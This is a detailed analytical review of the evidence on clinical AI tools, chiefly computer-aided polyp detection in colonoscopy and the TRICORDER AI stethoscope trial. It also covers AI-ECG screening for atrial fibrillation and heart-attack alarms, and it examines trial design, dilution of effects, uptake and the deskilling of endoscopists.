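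*Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection systems for adenomas during colonoscopy* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used stricter entry rules and included only 21 trials. In its main analysis, ENDO-AID, DEEP² and Eagle-Eye significantly raised the ADR, while GI Genius and CAD EYE did not. It does not include the 2020 Italian trial, COLO-DETECT or the American pragmatic trial, three of the most favourable studies of GI Genius. A product's rank can therefore depend on which trials the reviewers include.

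A significant result for one product and a non-significant one for another do not prove that the products differ, since the second may have fewer trials. The strongest sign of a real difference is for EndoVigilant. In both of its trials, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients when the software was on (36% against 37% in one, and 69% against 80% in the other). Simply adding the two trials together gives a difference of −3.6 points, with an interval from about −10 to +2.5. That is hard to reconcile with the average gain of seven or eight points, though it comes from only two trials.

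Even a careful ranking may soon be out of date. *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* notes that manufacturers do not disclose their training data, that each product was validated on different recordings, and that updates change performance. Shinozaki and colleagues cite research in which GI Genius became more sensitive with successive versions.

### The dispute over serrated lesions

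Sessile serrated lesions are part of a pathway that leads to an estimated 15% to 30% of colorectal cancers, according to Saridakis and colleagues. They are hard to see, and endoscopists find them in only about 5% to 7% of people at average risk.

Two network meta-analyses from 2026, each of 48 randomised trials, disagree on whether CADe helps. Shinozaki and colleagues, with 38,986 patients, found that ENDO-AID raised the share of patients found to have such a lesion by 36% (interval 3% to 79%) and GI Genius by 25% (8% to 46%). Saridakis and colleagues, with 34,106 participants, found no significant gain in detection of serrated lesions or advanced adenomas for any product.

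The two analyses include 48 trials each by coincidence. The second is apparently by Rafi and colleagues, and its title names five products. Shinozaki and colleagues include only 36 trials of those five products, so if Rafi and colleagues included no others, at least 12 of their 48 trials are different. Saridakis and colleagues note that both reviews also combine different software versions and lack direct comparisons between products.

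Because these lesions are rare, adding or dropping one or two trials could easily change whether a pooled result is significant. If doctors find one in 6% of patients, a 25% relative increase would raise that to 7.5%, or 15 more patients per 1,000. A trial would need about 4,400 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The review *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* analysed each product separately, and no product had more than 6,066 colonoscopies in total for this outcome. For most products the risk ratio was between 1.20 and 1.56. Two others, in whose trials doctors found very few of these lesions, had odds ratios of 1.01 and 2.76. None of these results was significant. Fan and colleagues found much smaller ratios, from 1.03 to 1.11, with confidence intervals so wide that they are consistent with almost any effect.

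Saridakis and colleagues report another source of uncertainty, which is that pathologists agree only moderately on which lesions are serrated, and experts reclassify about 11% of supposedly harmless hyperplastic polyps as sessile serrated lesions. A small gain is plausible for some products, but none of these analyses establishes one for CADe in general.

### What the extra detection costs

Soleymanjahi and colleagues found that endoscopists using CADe removed almost two more harmless polyps in every ten colonoscopies, or about 15 for each additional patient found to have an advanced lesion. Saridakis and colleagues report estimates of the relative increase from 11% to 39%, the highest from a meta-analysis of 28 trials. *Human-machine collaboration* suggests that the increase may be due to the software's limited ability to tell hyperplastic polyps from adenomas. Each removal carries a small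 risk of bleeding or injury and sends another sample to the pathologist.

The software adds a modest amount of time. Soleymanjahi and colleagues found that withdrawal took 0.53 minutes longer (interval 0.30 to 0.77), or about nine hours per 1,000 colonoscopies. The meta-analysis of 28 trials found an increase of only nine seconds. The difference may depend on whether trials counted the time spent removing polyps.

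These reviews measure false alarms only through such consequences. If the software draws a box around a bubble and the endoscopist dismisses it at a glance, that false alarm affects the results only by adding to the examination time. Fan and colleagues want future trials to report false-positive rates and alert fatigue, the tendency to stop heeding warnings after too many false ones.

Finding more adenomas also leads to more follow-up. Antzoulas and colleagues cite a pooled analysis by Mori and colleagues, in which the share of patients who qualified for more intensive surveillance under American guidelines rose from 8.4% to 11.3% with CADe (risk ratio 1.35, interval 1.16 to 1.57). That is 29 more people per 1,000, compared with about 12 more who had an advanced lesion. Most of the remaining patients would probably return early because the endoscopist had found several small adenomas.

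## Trials that gave the tool to whole practices and hospitals

In most of the trials so far, researchers made sure that the software ran for every patient in one of the groups. A health service that buys the software can't ensure this, because staff may not use it. Two large trials from 2026 tested the tools under these ordinary conditions. The researchers randomised general practices or hospitals to have the tool available, let staff use it as they chose, and counted the results for everyone those sites served.

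Such a trial measures the tool and its uptake together, which is what a buyer needs to know. But a useless tool in constant use and a good tool in a drawer both produce a null result. People on whom nobody used the tool still count, and they dilute any effect it had on the others. Let s be the share of all diagnoses that would have come from the examined patients even without the tool, and r the factor by which the tool multiplies diagnoses in those patients. Then, for the whole group:

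overall ratio = 1 + s × (r − 1)

If a tool doubles diagnoses, but staff use it only on patients who account for one diagnosis in ten, the overall ratio is 1.1.

### TRICORDER: an AI stethoscope in general practice

The larger of the two trials is the British one over which the pooled analyses of low-EF screening differed. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 general practices. AI stethoscopes went to 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients, while the other 109, with 851,242 patients, continued with usual care.

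The device is a digital stethoscope like the one in the Nigerian trial. A clinician holds it against the patient's chest for 15 seconds to record heart sounds and an ECG from a single angle. An app on the clinician's phone sends the recording to a remote server, where three algorithms check for an EF of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation and heart valve disease, each giving a yes or no result.

Under the trial's published protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), each practice was to have one training session, at which the team would pair the stethoscopes with the clinicians' own smartphones. The regional health authorities had approved a guideline on what to do after a positive result. Nobody had to use the device, and the trial set no rules about which patients to examine.

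The researchers counted new diagnoses of heart failure of any type in the records of all registered patients, and compared diagnoses made in the community with those that followed a hospital admission. According to the protocol, 70% to 80% of new diagnoses in Britain come only after an emergency admission, although most of these patients had seen a family doctor beforehand.

After 12 months, the incidence rate ratio for heart failure was 0.94 (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), and diagnoses had not shifted from hospital to the community. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not increase significantly either. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 22% rise in heart failure diagnoses. The trial was large enough to rule out a rise of that size, because the upper limit of the confidence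 interval was a 2% rise.

The raw counts look worse for the stethoscope than the published ratio. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, gives 1,342 new cases in the intervention practices and 1,984 in the others. These are 1.9 and 2.3 cases per 1,000 registered patients, a ratio of 0.82. The published ratio probably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between practices. A stethoscope seems unlikely to prevent diagnoses, so the lower rate in the intervention practices more likely reflects chance differences between the practices in each arm.

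Syfrah (2023), a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 24 months as the time for measuring the main outcomes, whereas the published result covers 12. A second year might have caught diagnoses that were still pending at 12 months, but use of the stethoscope was already falling during the first year.

### Fewer than two examinations per 100 patients

The intervention practices recorded 12,725 examinations with the AI stethoscope, or 1.8 for every 100 registered patients. The 972 clinicians who used it averaged 13 examinations each over the year.

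A low figure was to be expected, because the average registered patient was about 44 years old and most had no reason to have their heart examined. The protocol was based on about 60 stethoscope examinations per practice a year. Practices averaged 133, but these examinations still covered very few registered patients.

A 22% rise in heart failure diagnoses would have required about 300 extra diagnoses from those 12,725 examinations, or one for every 42. EAGLE's alerts added about one for every 200 ECGs. At that rate, the stethoscopes would have added about 64 diagnoses, a rise of less than 5%, which would have been too small for TRICORDER to detect reliably. The planned effect was therefore ambitious for a device that clinicians would use on so few people.

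Use was also very uneven. The physician Rubin Pillay summarises the figures in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, an article in his health technology newsletter. Five practices made 34% of all the recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth. The other 91 practices averaged about 92 examinations a year each. By the twelfth month, nearly 40% of practices had stopped using the device. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that 70% had stopped using it or seldom used it.

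The researchers planned to consider remedies such as more training if a six-month review found an average of fewer than five recordings per practice per month. The average over the whole year was about 11, because a few keen practices pulled it up. A limit based on the median practice would have been a better warning of low use.

Clinicians blamed the extra work. According to Pillay, the device did not connect to the electronic health record, so they had to type in the results by hand, and it was sometimes hard to get a clean signal. When the researchers asked what would help most, clinicians ranked a link to the record above payment for using the device.

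*Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, an earlier accuracy study from the same research group, suggested that upgrading a tool doctors already carry might overcome the problem of sustained use. In TRICORDER, the tool's familiar shape did not make up for the extra work of using a phone and an app and typing. The practices had volunteered for the trial, so their staff were probably keener than most.

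False alarms may also have put some clinicians off. The British Heart Foundation reports that two-thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for heart failure were found not to have it after a blood test or heart scan. A PPV of about one in three is respectable for a first check in general practice, and similar to the figure for Taiwanese inpatients. The researchers advise using the device on people with symptoms such as breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs, and not on healthy people, for whom the PPV would be much lower.

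### The patients who were examined

When the researchers first presented the trial, at a cardiology congress in August 2025, newspapers reported figures from a different, per-protocol analysis, which compares people by the care they received, unlike intention-to-treat. It compared patients examined with the AI stethoscope to similar patients from the control practices.

| Diagnosis | All registered patients | Examined patients against matched controls |
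|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.94 (0.86–1.02) | 2.33 (1.28–4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | No significant difference | 3.45 (2.24–5.32) |
| Valve disease | No significant difference | 1.92 (1.09–3.40) |

The British Heart Foundation, which helped fund the trial, announced the figures in the right-hand column and left out the result for all registered patients. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, wrote about the difference in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) after the full paper was published. He credits the researchers and *The Lancet* with putting the randomised comparison first in the paper, but gives the journal no credit for its announcement, which said that the stethoscopes "show promise".

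Lumley mainly objects that this comparison is no longer randomised. Clinicians chose whom to examine, and they presumably used a heart device when they suspected heart trouble. The controls were patients who had seen a clinician face to face at least once, for any reason. In a reader comment on Lumley's article, Florian Klinglmueller points out that the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease, all of which make heart failure more likely.

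The researchers tried to correct for this with propensity scores, which use a patient's age, illnesses and other recorded details to estimate how likely that patient was to have the examination. They compared each examined patient with a control who had a similar score. This method works well for recorded differences, but it cannot correct for a doctor's impression that a patient looks breathless, which is probably the main reason for using the stethoscope.

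Two 72-year-old women with high blood pressure, one in each arm, could have matching recorded details but see their doctors for different reasons. The first says she can no longer climb the stairs, and her doctor uses the AI stethoscope. The second has a sore knee. The first is far more likely to be diagnosed with heart failure within the year, whichever stethoscope her doctor uses.

The analysis also covers only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers could not link the others to their health records. If the missing patients differed from the rest, the result could be too high or too low.

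The trial's two results are also hard to reconcile. If the stethoscope really multiplied heart failure diagnoses by 2.33 in the people examined, the dilution formula implies that those people accounted for at most 1.5% of all diagnoses. With a larger share, the overall ratio would have exceeded 1.02, the upper end of its interval. But the examined patients made up as much as 1.8% of registered patients and were older and sicker than average, so their share of heart failure diagnoses should have been several times higher.

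This calculation is rough, since some examinations came late in the year and left little time for a diagnosis, but it suggests that much of the 2.33 comes from which patients the doctors chose to examine. A smaller benefit fits both results. At 1.28, the lower end of the per-protocol interval, the examined patients could account for up to 7% of all diagnoses without pushing the overall ratio above 1.02.

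The investigators interpreted the trial differently. In Medcalf's article, Patrik Bächtiger, one of the two lead researchers, says that the algorithms performed well and that the benefit depended on whether clinicians could use the device easily in a busy clinic. Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* also attributes the lack of an overall effect mainly to inconsistent use. Pillay adds that examined patients were diagnosed sooner for all three conditions.

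Low use would have hidden a real benefit, so the main result cannot show that the algorithms are poor, but that does not mean they helped. Faster diagnosis among examined patients is weak evidence of benefit, as is more frequent diagnosis, because a doctor who suspects heart failure also orders the blood test sooner.

A second study that Hinze describes offers some independent support for the device, though only for valve disease. Of 357 people aged 50 or over, only 13 had the heart sounds of moderate or severe valve disease. The AI stethoscope detected 12 of these cases (92.3%), and an ordinary stethoscope detected six (46.2%). Trained study staff, not family doctors, used the AI device, and several of the researchers were current or former employees of its maker.

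### The Veterans study: CADe in 42 hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. In late 2022 it bought more than 100 GI Genius devices, the CADe product used in many of the earlier trials. It could not afford enough for every site, so it allocated them to randomly selected medical centres, according to MedPath's *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*, a copy of the study's registry entry. This allowed a randomised comparison at little extra cost.

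Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 facilities that received the devices between October 2022 and February 2023 with 97 that did not. They gave each control facility a random imaginary start date so that they could also divide its colonoscopies into "before" and "after". The study covered 334,200 colonoscopies by 816 endoscopists.

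| | ADR before | ADR after | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 facilities with CADe | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 (3.48 to 4.74) |
| 97 control facilities | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 (−1.16 to −0.28) |

The rise at the equipped sites was 4.9 points larger than the change at the control sites. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and facilities, the odds ratio was 1.22 (interval 1.15 to 1.28), which at this baseline is also about five points. That is about one more patient with a detected adenoma for every 20 colonoscopies.

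Comparing each site with its own past cancels out differences between hospitals in their patients and doctors, if those differences stay the same over time. The control sites show what would have happened without the devices, including any general drift in how doctors work or record their findings.

The allocation may not have been fully random. According to a summary of slides that Dominitz presented in 2025, the VHA gave priority to facilities with a lower ADR and to a wide geographic spread. Sites with a low ADR in one period tend to have a higher one in the next, partly by chance, which would make the device look more effective than it is. But the two groups began only 1.1 points apart, so even if that whole gap would have closed without CADe, about 3.8 of the 4.9 points would remain.

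The registry classes the study as observational, and the VHA registered it in May 2023, after the last devices had been installed (Syfrah, 2023). Adenoma detection rate was the obvious endpoint for a polyp detector, so there is little reason to suspect that the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

### How much did the endoscopists use it?

The VHA had no record of which colonoscopies used the software, so the only evidence on uptake is a survey answered by 124 of the 269 endoscopists at the equipped sites. About three-quarters of them reported using CADe in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. That is far higher use than in TRICORDER, but endoscopists who liked the software may have been more willing to answer.

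It is not known how often doctors in the Veterans study used CADe, whereas in the earlier trials the software ran for every patient in one group. If doctors used it in 80% of colonoscopies and it made no difference to the rest, an overall gain of 4.9 points means a gain of about six points when it was on. At 60%, the gain would be about eight points, the same as the average in the pooled trials. So the smaller gain in the Veterans study need not mean that CADe works less well in routine practice.

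Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that 40% of endoscopists noticed no effect on their own adenoma detection rate, 46% a slight improvement and 2.4% a marked one. An endoscopist can hardly feel the difference between finding adenomas in 10 of 20 patients and in 11, so these impressions are a poor guide to whether the software works.

Half of the respondents thought CADe gave too many false alerts, but GI & Hepatology News reports that it did not seem to increase false positives. The researchers had no count of alerts, so they used a proxy, the rate at which doctors took samples of tissue that turned out to be harmless. That rate was similar in both groups after adjustment. Both findings could be true if endoscopists saw many false alerts and ignored them. Withdrawal time also did not change in the roughly 13,000 colonoscopies for which the VHA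 had recorded it.

### Gains at every level of skill

The study is the largest test so far of the idea that CADe helps only doctors who miss many adenomas. The researchers sorted endoscopists into five groups by their ADR before the devices arrived, and detection improved by a similar amount in each. Endoscopists who began above 65% also improved. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, told GI & Hepatology News that he had expected a larger gain for those with low rates.

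Sorting doctors by their past results can exaggerate the gain among those with low rates, as in the German trial. Here the control sites correct for this, because they show how many endoscopists would have reached the 40% benchmark without the software. Among those who began below 40%, 55% reached it at the equipped sites, compared with 20% at the control sites.

The gain did not depend on the endoscopist's specialty, sex or experience, but it was slightly larger in older patients, who have more adenomas. This agrees with the comparison across parallel-group trials, where a high ADR without the software did not predict a small gain.

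### What the Veterans study could not measure

The records did not include the size of the polyps, the reason for each colonoscopy or the number of advanced adenomas. The study therefore cannot show whether the extra polyps found were mostly tiny, as in the smaller trials. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that other research shows CADe also raises the detection of advanced polyps, but the pooled trials support at most a small increase.

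The equipped sites did not find significantly more cancers or, after adjustment, significantly more sessile serrated lesions. A detector is unlikely to change the number of cancers found during the examination, because most are large enough to see without it. The real test would be how many patients develop cancer in later years. Most of the patients were men, so the result may not apply exactly to women.

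The VHA used these results and the survey to decide to buy CADe for all its sites, and by 2025 it had sent 385 units to 153 facilities. That ended the comparison for new patients. The patients from the first months still form two groups that differ mainly in whether their hospital had the device, and researchers could compare the number of cancers in each group years from now. The VHA has also begun to record whether CADe is used in each procedure, which will help measure uptake but will not replace the lost control group. Dominitz directs the VHA programme that bought the devices, so the evaluators had also organised the purchase.

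### Why one raised its endpoint and the other did not

The two trials share a design but differ in nearly everything that determines dilution.

| | TRICORDER | Veterans study |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | Everyone registered with the practice | Everyone who had a colonoscopy |
| Use of the tool | 1.8 examinations per 100 people | Not recorded, but three-quarters of surveyed doctors reported using it in over 80% of screening and surveillance cases |
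| How common the finding is without the tool | About 2 new heart failure diagnoses per 1,000 people a year | An adenoma in about 510 of 1,000 colonoscopies |
| Steps between alert and endpoint | Blood test, scan, specialist, code in the record | Removal, pathologist's report |
| Result | Rate ratio 0.94 (0.86–1.02) | Odds ratio 1.22 (1.15–1.28) |

Convenience explains part of the contrast. Once somebody has switched CADe on, it analyses the whole examination, and the endoscopist only has to look at the screen. With the stethoscope, the clinician has to decide whether to use it for each patient, then needs a phone, a clean recording and some typing. Pillay makes a similar point by contrasting TRICORDER with EAGLE, whose alerts arrived automatically, but he overstates EAGLE's uptake by calling it near-complete. Its software read every ECG, yet doctors ordered a scan for only half of the patients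 it flagged.

Providing CADe does not guarantee that staff will use it or that it will help, either. In *Performance and attitudes toward real-time computer-aided polyp detection*, staff switched it on in only half of the colonoscopies. An earlier pragmatic trial of GI Genius at Stanford found no benefit, although most of the endoscopists liked and trusted AI in endoscopy (Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*).

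The choice of whom to count probably mattered more than how convenient the tool was to use. Everyone in the Veterans study was having the examination that the software assists, and doctors found an adenoma without help in about half of them. TRICORDER counted more than 700,000 people in the intervention practices, most of whom had no symptoms and were never examined with the stethoscope. Even if clinicians had used it on five times as many people, they would not have used it on more than nine in ten of those counted.

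The trials also differ in how long it takes to reach the endpoint after an alert. With CADe, the pathologist's report provides the diagnosis within days. After a positive result from the stethoscope, the doctor orders a blood test for a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, and its level determines how urgently the patient is sent for a scan and a specialist's opinion. According to the TRICORDER protocol, only 10% of patients complete this pathway on time, so some people flagged late in the trial may still have been waiting when the researchers counted the diagnoses.

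The heart failure endpoint also included cases the software is not designed to detect. The stethoscope's algorithm looks for an EF of 40% or less, but many people with heart failure have a higher one. The researchers reasonably counted every type of heart failure because British practices record the subtypes inconsistently.

A better-targeted trial of the same stethoscope could randomise practices in the same way but count only patients who come with new breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs, identified by the same rule in both arms. It would still include patients whom doctors chose not to examine with the device, but would leave out the hundreds of thousands who had no reason to be examined. However, doctors with a new heart device might record breathlessness more often than doctors without one, which could bias the comparison.

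## Non-randomised studies of the tools in routine use

Few hospitals that adopt these tools randomly assign which patients get them. They install the software, and researchers later compare the results with those from an earlier period or from patients who went without it. Such studies can include patients whom trials leave out and run long enough to reveal harms that build up slowly. For example, doctors who rely on the software may get worse at working without it.

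In these studies, the software is rarely the only difference between the groups being compared. A hospital's patients, staff and habits change over time, and doctors who choose to switch a tool on may differ from those who don't. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in their records, as in TRICORDER's matched comparison.

### Atrial fibrillation: the software and the heart monitor

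The Mayo Clinic's second model uses a normal ECG to estimate whether a person has atrial fibrillation at other times. Noseworthy and colleagues (2022) tested it on 1,003 patients who had a risk factor for stroke but no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. According to *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine*, both the patients the software rated high-risk and those it rated low-risk wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. The researchers also compared them with matched patients under usual care. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* (Askarinejad, Lane and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 10.6% of the high-risk patients and 3.6% of their matched controls over a median follow-up of 9.9 months.

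| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a monitor | 633 | 370 |
| Cases the monitor found | 48 (7.6%) | 6 (1.6%) |
| All cases during follow-up | about 67 (10.6%) | about 9 (2.4%) |
| Cases found in other ways | about 19 (3.0%) | about 3 (0.8%) |
| Cases under usual care | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Monitors per case the monitor found | 13 | 62 |

Almost all of the gain came from the monitor. Without the 48 cases it found, the rate in the high-risk group would have been about 3.0%, slightly below the rate under usual care. Some of the 48 would have been diagnosed later anyway, but a month of monitoring would probably raise the number of diagnoses in any group of older patients, with or without AI.

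The software identified the patients for whom monitors were most useful. If the clinic had monitored only the high-risk patients, it would have needed 633 monitors instead of 1,003 and missed six of the 54 cases. The study does not show whether a simpler rule, such as choosing the oldest patients, would have done as well.

Masumura, Ohno and colleagues (2025, *AI-ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation*) recruited people aged 40 or over at routine health checks in Shimizu, Japan. The software rated each person's risk of atrial fibrillation as low, moderate or high, and everyone wore a monitor for up to seven days. Among the 362 people in the analysis, the monitors found 11 new cases.

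Five of the 11 were among the 22 people whose ECGs the software could not classify, mostly because of extra beats or an unusual rhythm. Masumura and colleagues counted these 22 together with the moderate-risk and high-risk groups, and found that atrial fibrillation was much more common in the combined group than in the low-risk group (odds ratio 9.36, confidence interval 1.99 to 44.01). Without the 22 unclassified people, the odds ratio was 4.89, and the confidence interval (0.88 to 27.1) included 1.

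The other six cases were all in people aged 65 or over. The published counts let readers compare several ways of choosing whom to monitor among the 340 people with a classifiable ECG. CHADS₂ is a simple stroke-risk score based on age and medical history.

| Rule for choosing whom to monitor | People monitored | Cases found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| AI rating of moderate or high | 101 | 4 |
| CHADS₂ score of 1 or more | about 127 | 4 |
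| Age 65 or over | 130 | 6 |
| Age 65 or over and AI rating of moderate or high | 39 | 4 |

Selecting patients by age alone found every case and used only 29 more monitors than selecting them by the AI rating. The software seems most useful for narrowing down the older group, though six cases are far too few to rank these rules reliably.

Neither result shows that finding these cases prevents strokes. Askarinejad and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of four randomised trials of screening for atrial fibrillation, with 35,836 participants, in which screening lowered the risk of stroke by 9% (risk ratio 0.91, interval 0.84 to 0.99). A trial of AI-guided screening would need to be very large to detect such a modest benefit.

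### Heart attacks before and after the alarm

Before ARISE, researchers at the same Taipei institution tested a heart attack alarm without randomisation. *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Alarm Strategy Facilitates Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that combined the AI reading of the ECG with chest pain and a troponin blood test, and sent a text message to the emergency doctor and the cardiologist on duty. Median door-to-balloon time was 69 minutes in May to August of 2018 and 2019, and 61 minutes in the same months of 2020, when the alarm was running (p = 0.037).

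This result is based on only 57 patients before the change and 32 after it. The researchers excluded patients transferred from other hospitals and everyone whose treatment took longer than 90 minutes. An alarm might help those slow cases most. Excluding them could hide a benefit, because a patient treated in 85 minutes with the alarm, who would have waited 95 without it, would be counted only in the later group and raise its median.

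The alarm most directly affects the time from the ECG to the call for the catheter laboratory, which fell from six minutes to four, so much of the eight-minute gain may have had other causes. The covid-19 pandemic may also have changed who came to the hospital in the summer of 2020 and how busy it was.

The alarm could help when emergency doctors are slow to recognise a STEMI, as they were in four of the 59 cases in the 2020 period. In three of these, the cardiologist checked the ECG with the help of the alarm and treatment still began in time. In the fourth, both the emergency doctor and the cardiologist missed the heart attack. Rates of death, heart failure and further heart attacks over the next year did not differ significantly between the two periods, but 89 patients are too few to show a difference.

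### Alternate days in Busan

*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that reduced the problem of change over time by alternating days. During 2024, an emergency department in Busan, South Korea, showed doctors the software's reading of each ECG on some days and withheld it on others until they had recorded their own. The study included 1,524 adults with symptoms that suggested heart disease.

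Choi and colleagues conclude that bringing the software into the department improved detection of STEMI. Their main figures are a sensitivity of 96.7% with the software and 68.3% without it, and a specificity of 75.9% and 84.5%. These figures compare the software alone with doctors alone on 118 ECGs, all from the period when doctors worked without it, so they don't show how doctors performed with the software. The software marked 58 of the 60 STEMIs and the doctors marked 41. The software also raised 14 false alarms on the other 58 ECGs, compared with nine by the doctors.

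The published p values do not match these counts. For the difference of 17 detections, the usual test gives a p value much smaller than the published 0.027. For the difference of five false alarms, it gives one larger than the published 0.018, and that difference could be due to chance.

About half of the 118 ECGs showed a STEMI, a far higher proportion than in an ordinary emergency department. If 50 of every 1,000 patients had a STEMI, software with this accuracy would correctly flag 48 of them and wrongly flag about 229 other patients, so about one alarm in six would be correct.

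The average door-to-balloon time was 40.0 minutes on days with the software and 47.3 on days without it. The difference was largest in patients with unusual symptoms, who averaged 42.3 minutes with the software and 57.1 without it. Doctors are most likely to need a prompt for these patients. In-hospital mortality was almost identical, at 17.0% and 16.8%.

However, women made up 63.1% of patients on the days without the software and 48.3% on the days with it. With about 760 patients in each group, alternating days would almost never produce such a gap by chance, so either something else influenced who entered each group or the data contain errors. Patients on the software days also had fewer other illnesses but more often had the most urgent triage rating. Choi and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but the seven-minute gain is hard to trust when the cause of the imbalance is unknown.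 ARISE, which assigned dates at random, is better evidence that an alert speeds up treatment.

### Hospitals where CADe made no difference

In the randomised trials, CADe raised the ADR by about eight percentage points on average, but many studies of routine use have found no gain. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies that found no effect among experienced endoscopists. *Long-term impact of artificial intelligence on colorectal adenoma detection in high-risk colonoscopy* (Chow, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compared four groups totalling 1,008 colonoscopies. Across the groups, the ADR ranged from 38.1% to 42.0% and the share of patients with an advanced adenoma from 15.1% to 17.4%, and chance could explain the differences in both measures.

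One proposed reason is selective use. MDedge's *Who Is Helped by AI Use During Colonoscopy?* describes a study at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, where endoscopists chose when to switch the software on and adenoma detection did not improve. The article also suggests that some doctors keep disputing the device's output during the examination, while others trust it and look less carefully.

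Alert fatigue may also limit the benefit of CADe. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal by their order in the endoscopist's day. With CADe, the ADR was 49.9% in the first three procedures and 39.9% in later ones. Without it, the rates were 39.4% and 40.9%, so the software seemed to help only early in the day. Ordinary tiredness should have lowered the later rate without CADe as well. But the study was not randomised, and patients with later appointments may have differed from those seen earlier, so other studies need to confirm the pattern.

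A third reason is that skilled staff have less to gain. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had GI Genius, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which the Norwegian quality register uses in place of the ADR.

| Share with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before CADe | During CADe | After CADe |
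|---|---|---|---|
| Seven endoscopists with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six endoscopists with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group did better with the software, even after adjustment for differences between patients (odds ratio 1.43, interval 1.11 to 1.84), but the experienced group did not. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less willing to follow the software, and some of them found its sound signal disturbing. This measure ignores tiny adenomas, which made up most of the extra adenomas in the randomised trials. A real gain in ADR could therefore go unnoticed, though it would consist mainly of the polyps that matter least.

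Experience cannot explain every difference between studies, since the Veterans study found similar gains at all levels of skill. Among the positive before-and-after studies, *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* reports that the ADR at a rural hospital rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after it adopted CADe. The hospital's three endoscopists were a family doctor and two surgeons. One surgeon's detection rate rose by nine points and the other's by two.

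The studies that found no gain are weak evidence that the software itself has no effect, because many were small and few recorded how often it was switched on.

### The Polish study of lost skill

Randomised trials normally treat the patients without the software as representative of ordinary care. That assumption fails if using the software changes how doctors work when it is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect at four Polish centres.

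The centres introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date. The researchers compared only diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

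The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The published counts are broken down by centre.

| Centre | ADR without AI, before | ADR without AI, after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
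| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was nearly the same before (0.062) and after (0.063), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If the doctors lost skill, it seems to have mainly affected their detection of less dangerous growths. A drop in ADR made up of such growths should be given less weight, just as a gain would be.

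Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when software was marking polyps. Reduced attention is more plausible than a loss of ability, since these doctors had practised for an average of 27.6 years and the decline took only a few months.

### Objections and the reply

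The main objection is that the patients and the workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no record of withdrawal times. Patients from a waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in more than a third of cases, so no adjustment could fully account for any such difference.

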